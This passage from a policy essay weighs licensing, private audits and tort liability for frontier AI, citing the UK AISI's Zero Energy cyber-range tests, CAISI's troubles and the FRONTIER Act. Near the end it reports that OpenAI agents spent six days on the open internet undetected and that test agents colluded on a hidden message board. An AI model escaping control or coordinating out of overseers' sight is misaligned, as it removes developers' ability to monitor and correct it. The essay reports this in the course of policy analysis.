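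A frontier model can reach the late stage as soon as its developer publishes its weights. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. On that view, offering a model through the developer's own servers is better than publishing its weights, and a rule that expires after two years is better than a permanent one.

### How long does each institution take?

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed about 11 weeks later, in mid-November, based on the dates in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The last column of the table shows how many new models one company could launch at that rate in the time each institution took to do its work.

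| Process | Example | Time | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort case, from harm to verdict | Tesla Autopilot crash, April 2019 to August 2025 | 6 years 3 months | 30 |
| Revision of a voluntary standard | US Cybersecurity Framework, February 2022 to February 2024 | 2 years | 9 |
| Agency rule | Reporting of cyber incidents, from March 2022 and unsettled in June 2026 | Over 4 years | 20 |
| Federal-style statute | EU AI Act, April 2021 to June 2024 | 3 years 2 months | 15 |
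| State statute | SB 813 as an AI bill, March 2025 to September 2026 | 18 months | 7 |

A car using Tesla's driver-assistance system killed a young woman in Florida, and a jury found Tesla partly responsible. Tesla had updated the software many times before the verdict.

The agency rule comes from a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents. Khan noted in June 2026 that a reportable incident still had no settled definition, and expects a similar fight over what counts as a "critical safety incident" in AI. Some agencies are slower still. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average to develop.

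The first draft of the EU's AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations.

The table makes courts look worse than they are. Developers have to take reasonable care long before any verdict, and that duty doesn't go out of date the way a rule naming a particular test or number of FLOP does. The pacing problem therefore mostly affects detailed rules, which is a point in favor of tort law.

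Slow verdicts still weaken the incentive to be careful. In the earlier hospital example, a developer that skips $8 million of testing and monitoring faces a 1% chance of owing $2 billion, an expected cost of $20 million. Suppose it would pay six years later and discounts future money at 20% a year because it is growing fast. The $20 million is then worth about $6.7 million today, less than the $8 million the developer saves by skipping the testing and monitoring. Courts can offset part of this effect by adding interest to an award.

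Private bodies can be slow too. The International Organization for Standardization says a new standard usually takes about three years because experts from many countries have to agree on it. A single organization can move much faster. Anthropic revised its safety policy in March 2025 and again in May. But the May revision narrowed the kinds of insider theft the company had to guard against under one of its security standards, about a week before it released a model under that standard.

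The competing bodies in Ball's plan could also revise their standards without anyone else's agreement, and developers could press them for convenient changes. Certification's speed is an advantage only if something prevents developers from doing this. California's experience won't resolve the question soon, since the state may have no approved IVOs until 2028.

### Can a public body test frontier models?

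The best evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Developers give it access to leading models before release. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for it.

AISI tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

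AISI also spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak point for the models to find. Zero Energy had no such weak point and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, and Constantin's article give the results:

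| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

A public body can therefore measure at least one dangerous ability in the newest models, and the testing itself is quick. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, about a week before the launch. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking, so the public did not have to rely on the company's word alone.

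The tests were less suited to deciding whether OpenAI should release the models. AISI ran them with the cyber safeguards switched off, so they don't show whether a criminal could get past the safeguards on the public version. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI also published about two weeks after the launch. A licensing agency would need evidence about the safeguards before launch.

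Building the test is the slow part. One range took five months to build, and at its recent rate OpenAI could launch two models in that time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to be a lot longer before models beat Zero Energy. Two models now succeed every time, so only their speed and cost show which is better. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) had described the same problem across the field in July.

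Irregular, a private tester, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the most difficult group. These results suggest a large improvement, but a less sudden one than on Zero Energy, where OpenAI's models went from complete failure to complete success in one step. The difference is a good reason not to base a decision on a single test.

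### Why is the American institute weaker?

CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of government spending.

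IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, staffing alone would use up $10 million with about 28 people. The estimate is based on a salary of $195,200, which is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington but far below the industry salaries that Mueller and Yoo cite. The government can pay some senior researchers more than the ordinary limit. OpenAI wants CAISI to have the flexible hiring powers that Congress gave the federal semiconductor program, but Khan thinks these would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap with industry.

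NIST reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2. Both are Chinese open-weight models, so CAISI could study them without the developers' help. To test an American model before release, it needs a voluntary agreement with the company. Access within the government has also been uneven. IFP says that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still could not use Mythos weeks after its release.

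AISI depends on developers' cooperation too. A company that expected a bad result could refuse to take part, or show the testers less. A licensing law would solve this, because a developer that withheld its model would get no license. A law that made evaluation compulsory without letting the agency block a release, as OpenAI proposes, would also solve it.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

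CAISI has supporters on the right. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress increase CAISI's funding and protect its mission from political turnover. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AISI's record suggests that American weakness is largely due to money and politics, which Congress could change.

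### Could the government do all the testing itself?

Khan argues that government might have the knowledge and speed to judge frontier AI. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, as with the many cloud computing services that federal agencies buy. But only about five companies develop frontier models. Government testers would not depend on those companies for their income, and they could use classified intelligence about foreign hackers or biological weapons. Khan also finds no real supply of qualified private auditors, so officials might be ready sooner.

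The workload looks manageable. If five developers each launched a model every 11 weeks, the government would have about 24 models a year to test. In the earlier queue example, three teams could review 36. The workload would grow if the government also tested minor updates and models that companies use only internally. Khan accepts that a mixture of public and private testers may be reasonable in that case.

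Khan also concedes that the government currently lacks the necessary access, methods and talent. A draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, which is more than IFP's estimate. Khan expects that expert staff and classified computing facilities would be the hardest things to buy, while running tests is comparatively cheap.

With a single government tester, one mistaken method would affect every developer. And a cyber range can't show whether a company's staff follow its security rules or report their concerns, so somebody would still have to audit the company. Khan's argument is strongest for tests of the models themselves, where it favors licensing, or at least compulsory government evaluation, over private certification.

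### What can courts find out?

Courts, unlike AISI, have a process called discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand internal documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

Discovery in a lawsuit can reveal what a regulator missed. In 2010 Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a crash after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet slipped and cut the engine. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer found that General Motors had redesigned the switch without changing its part number, and the lawyer questioned the company's engineer about it under oath. Federal safety officials had considered investigating that type of car in 2007 and decided against it. General Motors began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths.

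If patients sued over the hospital attack, discovery could show what the developer's tests had found before release and whether anyone had objected. Voluntary testers might never see those records. But the patients could get them only after the attack, and the public might not see them at all, because courts often keep company documents confidential and most cases settle.

Courts are worse at deciding technical questions. Most American judges are generalists, and Justice Elena Kagan joked in 2023 that the nine members of the Supreme Court were not the greatest experts on the internet. A federal judge has to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. The jurors, who usually have no technical training, then choose between experts paid by each side. Judges can appoint a neutral expert but rarely do.

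A jury answers an easier question than a regulator because it looks back at one attack, perhaps with a record of every request the criminal made. Courts are therefore well placed to punish a developer that hid or ignored a known danger, but poorly placed to decide how strong a safeguard should have been. A jury would make that decision better with a good outside standard or test results from a body like AISI.

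### Who might capture each institution?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competitors. Politicians can also capture an institution by using it for their own ends.

**Government agencies** need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people have worked for the developers. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Khan thinks this revolving door is nearly unavoidable and wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. A regulator could also hardly accept a gift from the companies it regulated like the one OpenAI and Anthropic are making to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits. That laboratory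 is separate from AISI, and its job is to detect biological threats.

Khan worries most about who decides how to measure danger. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure how far AI systems can improve themselves, and would rely on the developers' data. The companies could then influence what counts as dangerous, even though CAISI had the final say. American law normally requires an agency to invite public comment and give reasons before it changes a binding rule. These steps make it harder for companies to capture the agency, but they take time, so an agency built for speed is easier to capture.

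Politics has been the more visible problem at CAISI. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). ABC News reports that the center had stopped publishing its research by November. Two former officials also said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both may be right, but customers, juries and voters can't use unpublished findings, and OpenAI's plan depends on publication.

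**Private standards bodies** are most vulnerable to pressure from the developers who pay them. Politicians can also pressure them by threatening to withdraw their approval. Giving the industry a formal role is another risk. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have given businesses that develop or use AI two of the seven seats on the commission that wrote the standards, according to the Assembly committee's staff analysis. McNerney later removed the commission from the bill.

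**Courts** are probably the hardest to capture because there are so many of them, but companies sometimes try. After a jury ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million, its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a new judge to West Virginia's highest court. The judge then joined a 3–2 vote to overturn the award. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that he should not have taken part.

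Companies can also shape the law by lawful means. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a company facing many similar lawsuits can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so judges write most of their precedents in cases that favor the company. An AI developer facing dozens of similar cases could do the same.

### Can any institution keep up?

When nobody has a good test for a new danger, changing the institution in charge doesn't help much. A licensing agency wouldn't know whether to approve a model, and a private auditor wouldn't know whether to certify it. A jury in a negligence case would have to decide what a careful developer could have known at the time. If that was very little, the developer would probably win, so negligence law is less effective when the technology is changing quickly.

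Strict liability would make the developer pay even then, but a company would still have little reason to guard against a danger it doesn't recognize or couldn't pay for.

Licensing has a different advantage, because an agency could refuse to allow a release until somebody had built a suitable test. The pacing problem, usually an argument against government approval, assumes that the technology will keep moving at its own speed. If the test took five months to build, as Zero Energy did, hospitals would wait five months for a model that could help defend them, and foreign developers would not have to wait.

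Better tools might shorten the delay. OpenAI suggests using AI in outside assessments of frontier developers, though the assessors would then probably depend on models made by the companies they were assessing.

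## Can the three tools be combined?

The law can use both advance testing and lawsuits. A tester such as Britain's AISI can measure what a model can do before anyone gets hurt, and a court can order a company to hand over its files after someone has been. American drug companies, for example, need federal approval to sell a drug and can still be sued if it injures people. A legislature that wants something similar for AI has to decide how demanding the advance rules should be and how obeying or breaking them should affect a lawsuit.

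### A minimum standard plus liability

Steven Shavell's 1983 model, published in its final form in 1984, explains why combining a single standard with liability often works better than using either alone. The standard makes every firm take basic precautions, even those that expect to escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay the damages. The threat of lawsuits then makes the most dangerous firms do more than the standard requires.

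Suppose criminals could misuse the models of three developers, and an attack would do $1 billion of harm with the first developer's model, $3 billion with the second's and $20 billion with the third's. Each developer can take the two precautions from the earlier hospital example. Testing and monitoring cost $8 million and cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.5%. Stronger safeguards cost another $30 million and cut it to 0.1%. All three developers could pay for the harm, but victims collect only half the time. The table shows each developer's spending plus the expected harm, in millions of dollars. The figures are again invented.

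| Policy | $1 billion of harm | $3 billion of harm | $20 billion of harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 10 | 30 | 58 | 98 |
| Everyone must test | 13 | 23 | 108 | 144 |
| Everyone must test and add safeguards | 39 | 41 | 58 | 138 |
| Everyone must test, plus liability | 13 | 23 | 58 | 94 |

With liability alone, the $3 billion developer skips testing because it expects to pay for only half the harm, while the $20 billion developer still takes both precautions. A regulator acting alone should require both precautions from everyone, since nothing else restrains the most dangerous developer. When liability also restrains that developer, it is better to require only testing as the minimum. Shavell's model similarly finds that the best regulatory standard is generally lower when liability also applies.

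The minimum makes the safest developer spend $8 million to avoid $5 million of expected harm, a waste of $3 million. With two more developers like it, the combination would cost more than liability alone ($120 million versus $118 million). Exempting smaller or less risky developers avoids some of this waste. A minimum would be pointless if victims were always fully compensated, because each developer would then choose the right precautions without one.

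A low minimum standard is a mistake where liability gives companies almost no incentive to take precautions. The $500 billion company would not buy the $200 million safeguard against a $10 trillion catastrophe just to avoid lawsuits, so the standard would have to require it.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to combine the tools in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). They studied negligence when firms don't know how much care a court will demand. A firm may spend too much on care if a little extra would almost certainly satisfy a jury, or too little if verdicts are so erratic that extra care barely improves its chances. A regulatory minimum can correct the underspending but not the overspending. The minimum can be set below the ideal level of care because liability still pushes firms above it.

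Frontier developers probably face the erratic kind of uncertainty, at least for new dangers, because no jury has yet decided what counts as reasonable care against those dangers. A published standard might also make verdicts more predictable, depending on how much weight courts give it.

### What does breaking or meeting the standard prove?

In most states, breaking a safety statute without a good excuse is automatically negligence (negligence per se). California presumes negligence, and some states treat the violation only as evidence of it. The injured person must also have suffered the kind of harm the statute aims to prevent. In an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship whose owner had not provided the pens the law required. The sheep's owner lost the lawsuit because Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep animals on board.

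AI laws that only require developers to publish documents could run into the same difficulty. The hospital's patients could hardly argue that a developer's failure to publish a document caused the attack. A law that required developers to run the tests would help the patients much more.

Meeting a standard is normally only evidence of care, but legislatures sometimes give it more weight. In 1995 Michigan barred most product liability suits over FDA-approved drugs, and it repealed that law in 2023. Texas presumes that a drug's warnings were adequate if the FDA approved them. Plaintiffs can overcome the presumption only in a few ways listed in the statute, such as by showing that the company withheld information from the agency. New Jersey and Ohio block punitive damages over approved drugs but still allow compensation.

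Congress can go further and preempt, or displace, state law. A company can then argue that the state cannot hold it to a different standard, however careless it was. In 2008 the US Supreme Court blocked most claims that a medical device with full FDA approval should have been safer. The next year it let a patient who lost part of her arm sue over a drug label that the FDA had also approved. Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for drugs.

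A clause that preserves lawsuits doesn't always work either. A federal car safety law said that obeying it did not exempt anyone from common-law liability (liability under judge-made rules). But in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and a verdict for the driver would have taken that choice away.

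Suppose the developer in the hospital case had passed its latest audit. The audit standard did not require account monitoring, and the patients can prove that monitoring would have stopped the attack.

| Legal effect of passing | The patients' position |
|---|---|
| Evidence of care, as under California's SB 813 | The jury weighs the audit against the missing monitoring |
| No punitive damages | They can win compensation, but Weil's extra damages for catastrophic risk are unavailable |
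| A strong presumption, as in Texas | They lose unless they fit a listed exception, such as the developer hiding information from the auditor |
| A complete defense | They lose |
| Federal preemption of the claim | The judge dismisses the case, perhaps before they see any internal documents |

If the developer had instead broken the standard and the auditor had missed it, the patients would have a much stronger case, because in most states they would only have to prove that the violation caused their injuries.

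On economic grounds, it is better to treat the audit as evidence than as a complete defense. If the standard is a deliberately low minimum, a developer that could do $20 billion of harm needs a reason to exceed it. A complete defense or preemption removes that reason, and the cost of the combination in the first table returns to $144 million.

### Illinois: compulsory audits backed by lawsuits

In the spring of 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, also a frontier safety law, began with a similar requirement but lost it after fierce opposition, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* still listed SB 315 as awaiting the governor's signature. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) counts it among existing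 state laws, though its audits had not begun.

The statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI, and gives no state agency explicit power to write better ones. Developers choose and pay the auditors. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit would then discourage a developer from hiring an auditor that approves everything without real scrutiny.

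That threat works only if a jury can question how the audit was done. A jury that learned the developer had picked the most lenient auditor available might give the audit little weight. If Illinois ever made passing an audit a complete defense, developers would benefit most from buying an audit they were certain to pass.

### The Great American AI Act

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The bill would require large frontier developers to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI and undergo a new audit every six months. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. This ban is narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that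 the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

Few people liked the trade. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Courts would probably judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its stated subject. A child safety law for chatbots might then be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

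On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised version of the frontier part, in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
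| How often it reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
| What states may not do | Specifically regulate model development | Impose new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting |
| How long the ban lasts | Three years | No end date |

Developers below the top tier would need a simpler yearly audit if they spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue. The audit would check whether they follow their own published safety plans.

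The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor as of September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### What would the FRONTIER Act combine?

The FRONTIER Act uses some form of all three tools. IVOs would check the largest developers, and the bill gives those developers no liability shield. The closest it comes to licensing is that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally.

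The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is easier to pass than the Hand formula, which compares the cost of each further precaution with the expected harm it would avoid. Suppose the model that creates $1 billion of expected harm through a possible $10 trillion catastrophe also brings $10 billion of benefits. It would pass the IVO's test without the $200 million safeguard, even though that safeguard would avoid $500 million of expected harm. The under secretary could close this gap by writing stricter minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, but the bill does not specify how strict they must be.

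The tools combine better for smaller disasters. If an IVO recommended monitoring accounts for hacking, the developer would have to reply in writing within 14 days, but it could apparently refuse without breaking the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. But if a developer refused and was then sued over the hospital attack, it would have to explain its refusal to a jury.

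The bill does protect the auditors. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because one lawsuit over a $2 billion attack would bankrupt most auditors. But credit rating agencies had similar protection before 2008, according to Hadfield and Clark, and here it would leave the government as almost the only check on a lenient IVO. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

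The power to suspend models has clearer rules than the Commerce Department followed in June. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require new findings. Federal officials could use only this power to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so an export-control letter on that ground would be unenforceable. Officials could still try to cite a different ground.

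Courts could not review the first order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable for only 18 days, so the government could repeat that episode under the bill without a judge ever deciding whether the evidence supported the order.

### Would the patients keep their lawsuit?

The June draft would have preserved common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The July bill does not name these remedies. It preserves "generally applicable laws", which should include negligence, but it bars states from enforcing any "other requirement" that puts new obligations on developers in the three areas it covers. The Supreme Court has interpreted "requirement" in other statutes to include the duties that courts enforce through tort suits.

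The hospital's patients could therefore probably still argue that the developer's safeguards were too weak. It is less clear that they could argue that the developer should have hired a stricter auditor or disclosed more about the model's dangers. A sentence like the one in the June draft would remove much of the doubt. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a Republican Senate bill, includes such a sentence. It would displace state laws on catastrophic risk but expressly preserve common law, as National Law Review explains.

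The bill may also preempt more than its sponsors intend. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the preemption is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But the clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents" without limiting them to catastrophes, so a state might be unable to require AI developers to report harm to medical patients. Americans for Responsible Innovation raises a similar concern about patients and consumers.

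### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" and says the law should keep companies accountable for severe harm. The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower shield, such as a presumption of care or a ban on punitive damages for developers that pass an audit. OpenAI also wants Congress to build on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, then preempt state laws that address the same risks. It calls this "reverse federalism" because the states develop the rules and the federal government adopts them.

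Anthropic is clearer that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. It says Congress should preempt state law only if the federal system is at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risks. Courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states, and people should keep their claims under state law.

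The FRONTIER Act meets OpenAI's conditions more easily than Anthropic's. It has no developer shield and limits preemption to a few subjects, which both companies should like. But it does not require courts to favor the states when the text is unclear. It also lacks the whistleblower protection that both companies want from Congress, although state whistleblower laws would probably remain in force.

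### What if the state rules end first?

If Congress enacted the July bill on January 1, 2027, the ban on new state duties would start that day, as would the requirement that developers publish a report with each new frontier model. The incident reporting system and IVO licensing rules would be due by June 30. Large developers would not need a federal safety plan or a compliance audit until January 2028. The largest would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first available one, so if the government did that in late 2027, some might wait until late 2028.

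In the meantime, California could lose its power to make developers follow their published safety plans, and Illinois's audits might never begin. Developers could dispute even this, because the bill blocks only "new" obligations and SB 53 was already in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for private auditors to take years to develop, which is plausible given California's slow timetable for approving IVOs under SB 813.

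The gap would probably do limited harm if it lasted only a year, because the leading developers already publish safety plans and would have little reason to take them down. It would be worse if the ban on state rules stayed but the replacement never worked properly, because the department was short of staff or its leaders lost interest. In that case, the June draft would have returned power to the states after three years, whereas the July bill would require Congress to pass another law to do that.

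Something similar happened with health insurance. A 1974 federal law on employee benefits displaced many state claims against insurers. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that patients whose employer health plans had refused to pay for treatment could not sue under state law for the injuries that followed. The federal law let them recover the value of the treatment but not damages for the injury, and Congress has not changed that.

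Congress could avoid the problem by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. For example, Illinois audits would continue until the first federal audits were complete. OpenAI wants preemption once a federal framework is "in place", which could mean either when Congress passes the law or when the system starts working. If preemption waited until the system was working, developers would have to follow both state and federal rules for a year or two. That should cost them fairly little, because the federal bill copies much of its disclosure system from the state laws it would replace.

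## Who prefers which tool, and why?

The FRONTIER Act appeals to people who disagree about much else. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank on the right, calls it the most promising bill so far on the risks of frontier AI. He quotes Charlie Bullock, who criticized the June draft, as calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

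Most people in this debate would accept some mixture of the three tools. They disagree about which one to rely on most and whom to trust to run it.

### Dean Ball's path

In early 2025 Ball favored voluntary certification, with a safe harbor as the reward. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, he admitted that private governance would give the AI field a great deal of power, but he thought the risk was worth taking.

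*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) takes up a different question, whom a frontier AI law should cover, and proposes regulating companies instead of models. A law might apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year, or plans to this year.

Most earlier proposals covered models above a training compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Such models also improve when given more compute to work on each question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Lawyers could also argue at length about what to count, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the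 developer restarts it from a saved copy.

A law could instead cover models with a dangerous ability, but then a developer could stay outside it by not looking for that ability.

Some dangers come from the developer as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might have a very capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does contain it. Each might pass a test alone, yet the two could be dangerous together. A spy could also steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage a security system, without ever accessing a regulated model. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's own processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, seldom does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

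They also distrust rules about particular uses of AI. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk assessments for AI systems that affected decisions such as hiring. Read literally, it might have covered a company that posted a job ad on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

A developer might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious. The harder problem is that dangerous abilities spread to developers that spend less. If the model in the hospital attack came from a company that spent $300 million a year, the law would not apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

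They also leave open what the law should require. Their examples range from publishing safety information to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Regulating companies is therefore compatible with licensing, since a legislature could license the developer without regulating its individual models.

Dean Ball worked at the White House for five months in 2025. By December, he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years and called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat, according to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (80000_Hours, 2025). The podcast episode's full title adds that "we shouldn't regulate it yet," and Ball said in the episode that his big concern was locking society into a bad arrangement.

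Six months later, in *What Should Be Done*, published in late June 2026, Ball wanted Congress to turn the state disclosure laws into federal law and have private auditors check whether each lab follows its own safety framework. The auditors would also examine how the lab controls AI systems that help build their successors. A federal agency or council would license the auditors, who might each specialize in one danger.

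Ball accepts that some people will want the government to do the auditing, but objects that agencies can't match private salaries or buy large amounts of computing power quickly. He also hopes that foreign regulators would trust a private auditor more than a US government agency, which might spare American companies some duplicate rules in Europe.

The safe harbor, which was so important in 2025, is now one of several rewards. The government could also buy models only from certified labs, or require the largest labs to get a certificate before they can operate. Requiring a certificate comes close to licensing the company, because the government would decide who may issue the certificates. Officials would still have no routine say over individual models.

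Ball concedes that the auditors would at first hold labs only to their own promises. If the developer of the hospital model had never promised to monitor accounts for hacking, it could pass the audit without doing so. Ball replies that nobody else yet knows how to write better standards, and that auditors working inside the labs might learn how.

By then Ball had accepted a job at OpenAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on June 18 that he would lead a new team on frontier policy and internal governance. Ball wrote that the essay did not represent OpenAI's views.

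### Other conservatives who expect AGI

Ball is the best-known of the AGI-aware conservatives, people on the right who expect transformative AI soon but still want light regulation. An April commentary from his think tank sums up the position in its title, *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026).

Samuel Hammond, FAI's director of AI policy, sounds more alarmed. He told the Center for Humane Technology that AGI is probably quite near and that institutions will change as much as they did after the industrial revolution. He once proposed a government project for AI safety on the scale of the Apollo program, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), written after the July break-ins, Hammond notes that OpenAI's agents spent six days on the open internet before anyone detected them, and that agents in the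 company's test systems had been colluding on a hidden message board since early May. Lawsuits after the fact are not enough when a developer can't control its agents, but Hammond's public writing does not commit him to one of the three tools.

King prefers licensed private auditors. He expects the FRONTIER Act to attract former lab engineers and insurance experts, who would compete to do good work. But he also says no developer wants an auditor known for being slow or expensive, and a fast, cheap audit may be a shallow one. King relies on the Commerce Department to revoke the licenses of auditors who do shoddy work.

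King wants two provisions of the bill changed. First, the strictest audits apply only to developers that pass both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a company that spent $15 billion on research but had no revenue would escape them. Second, officials can raise the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it. The second provision has the weakness of model thresholds that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, even though the bill otherwise regulates companies.

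### Free-market skeptics

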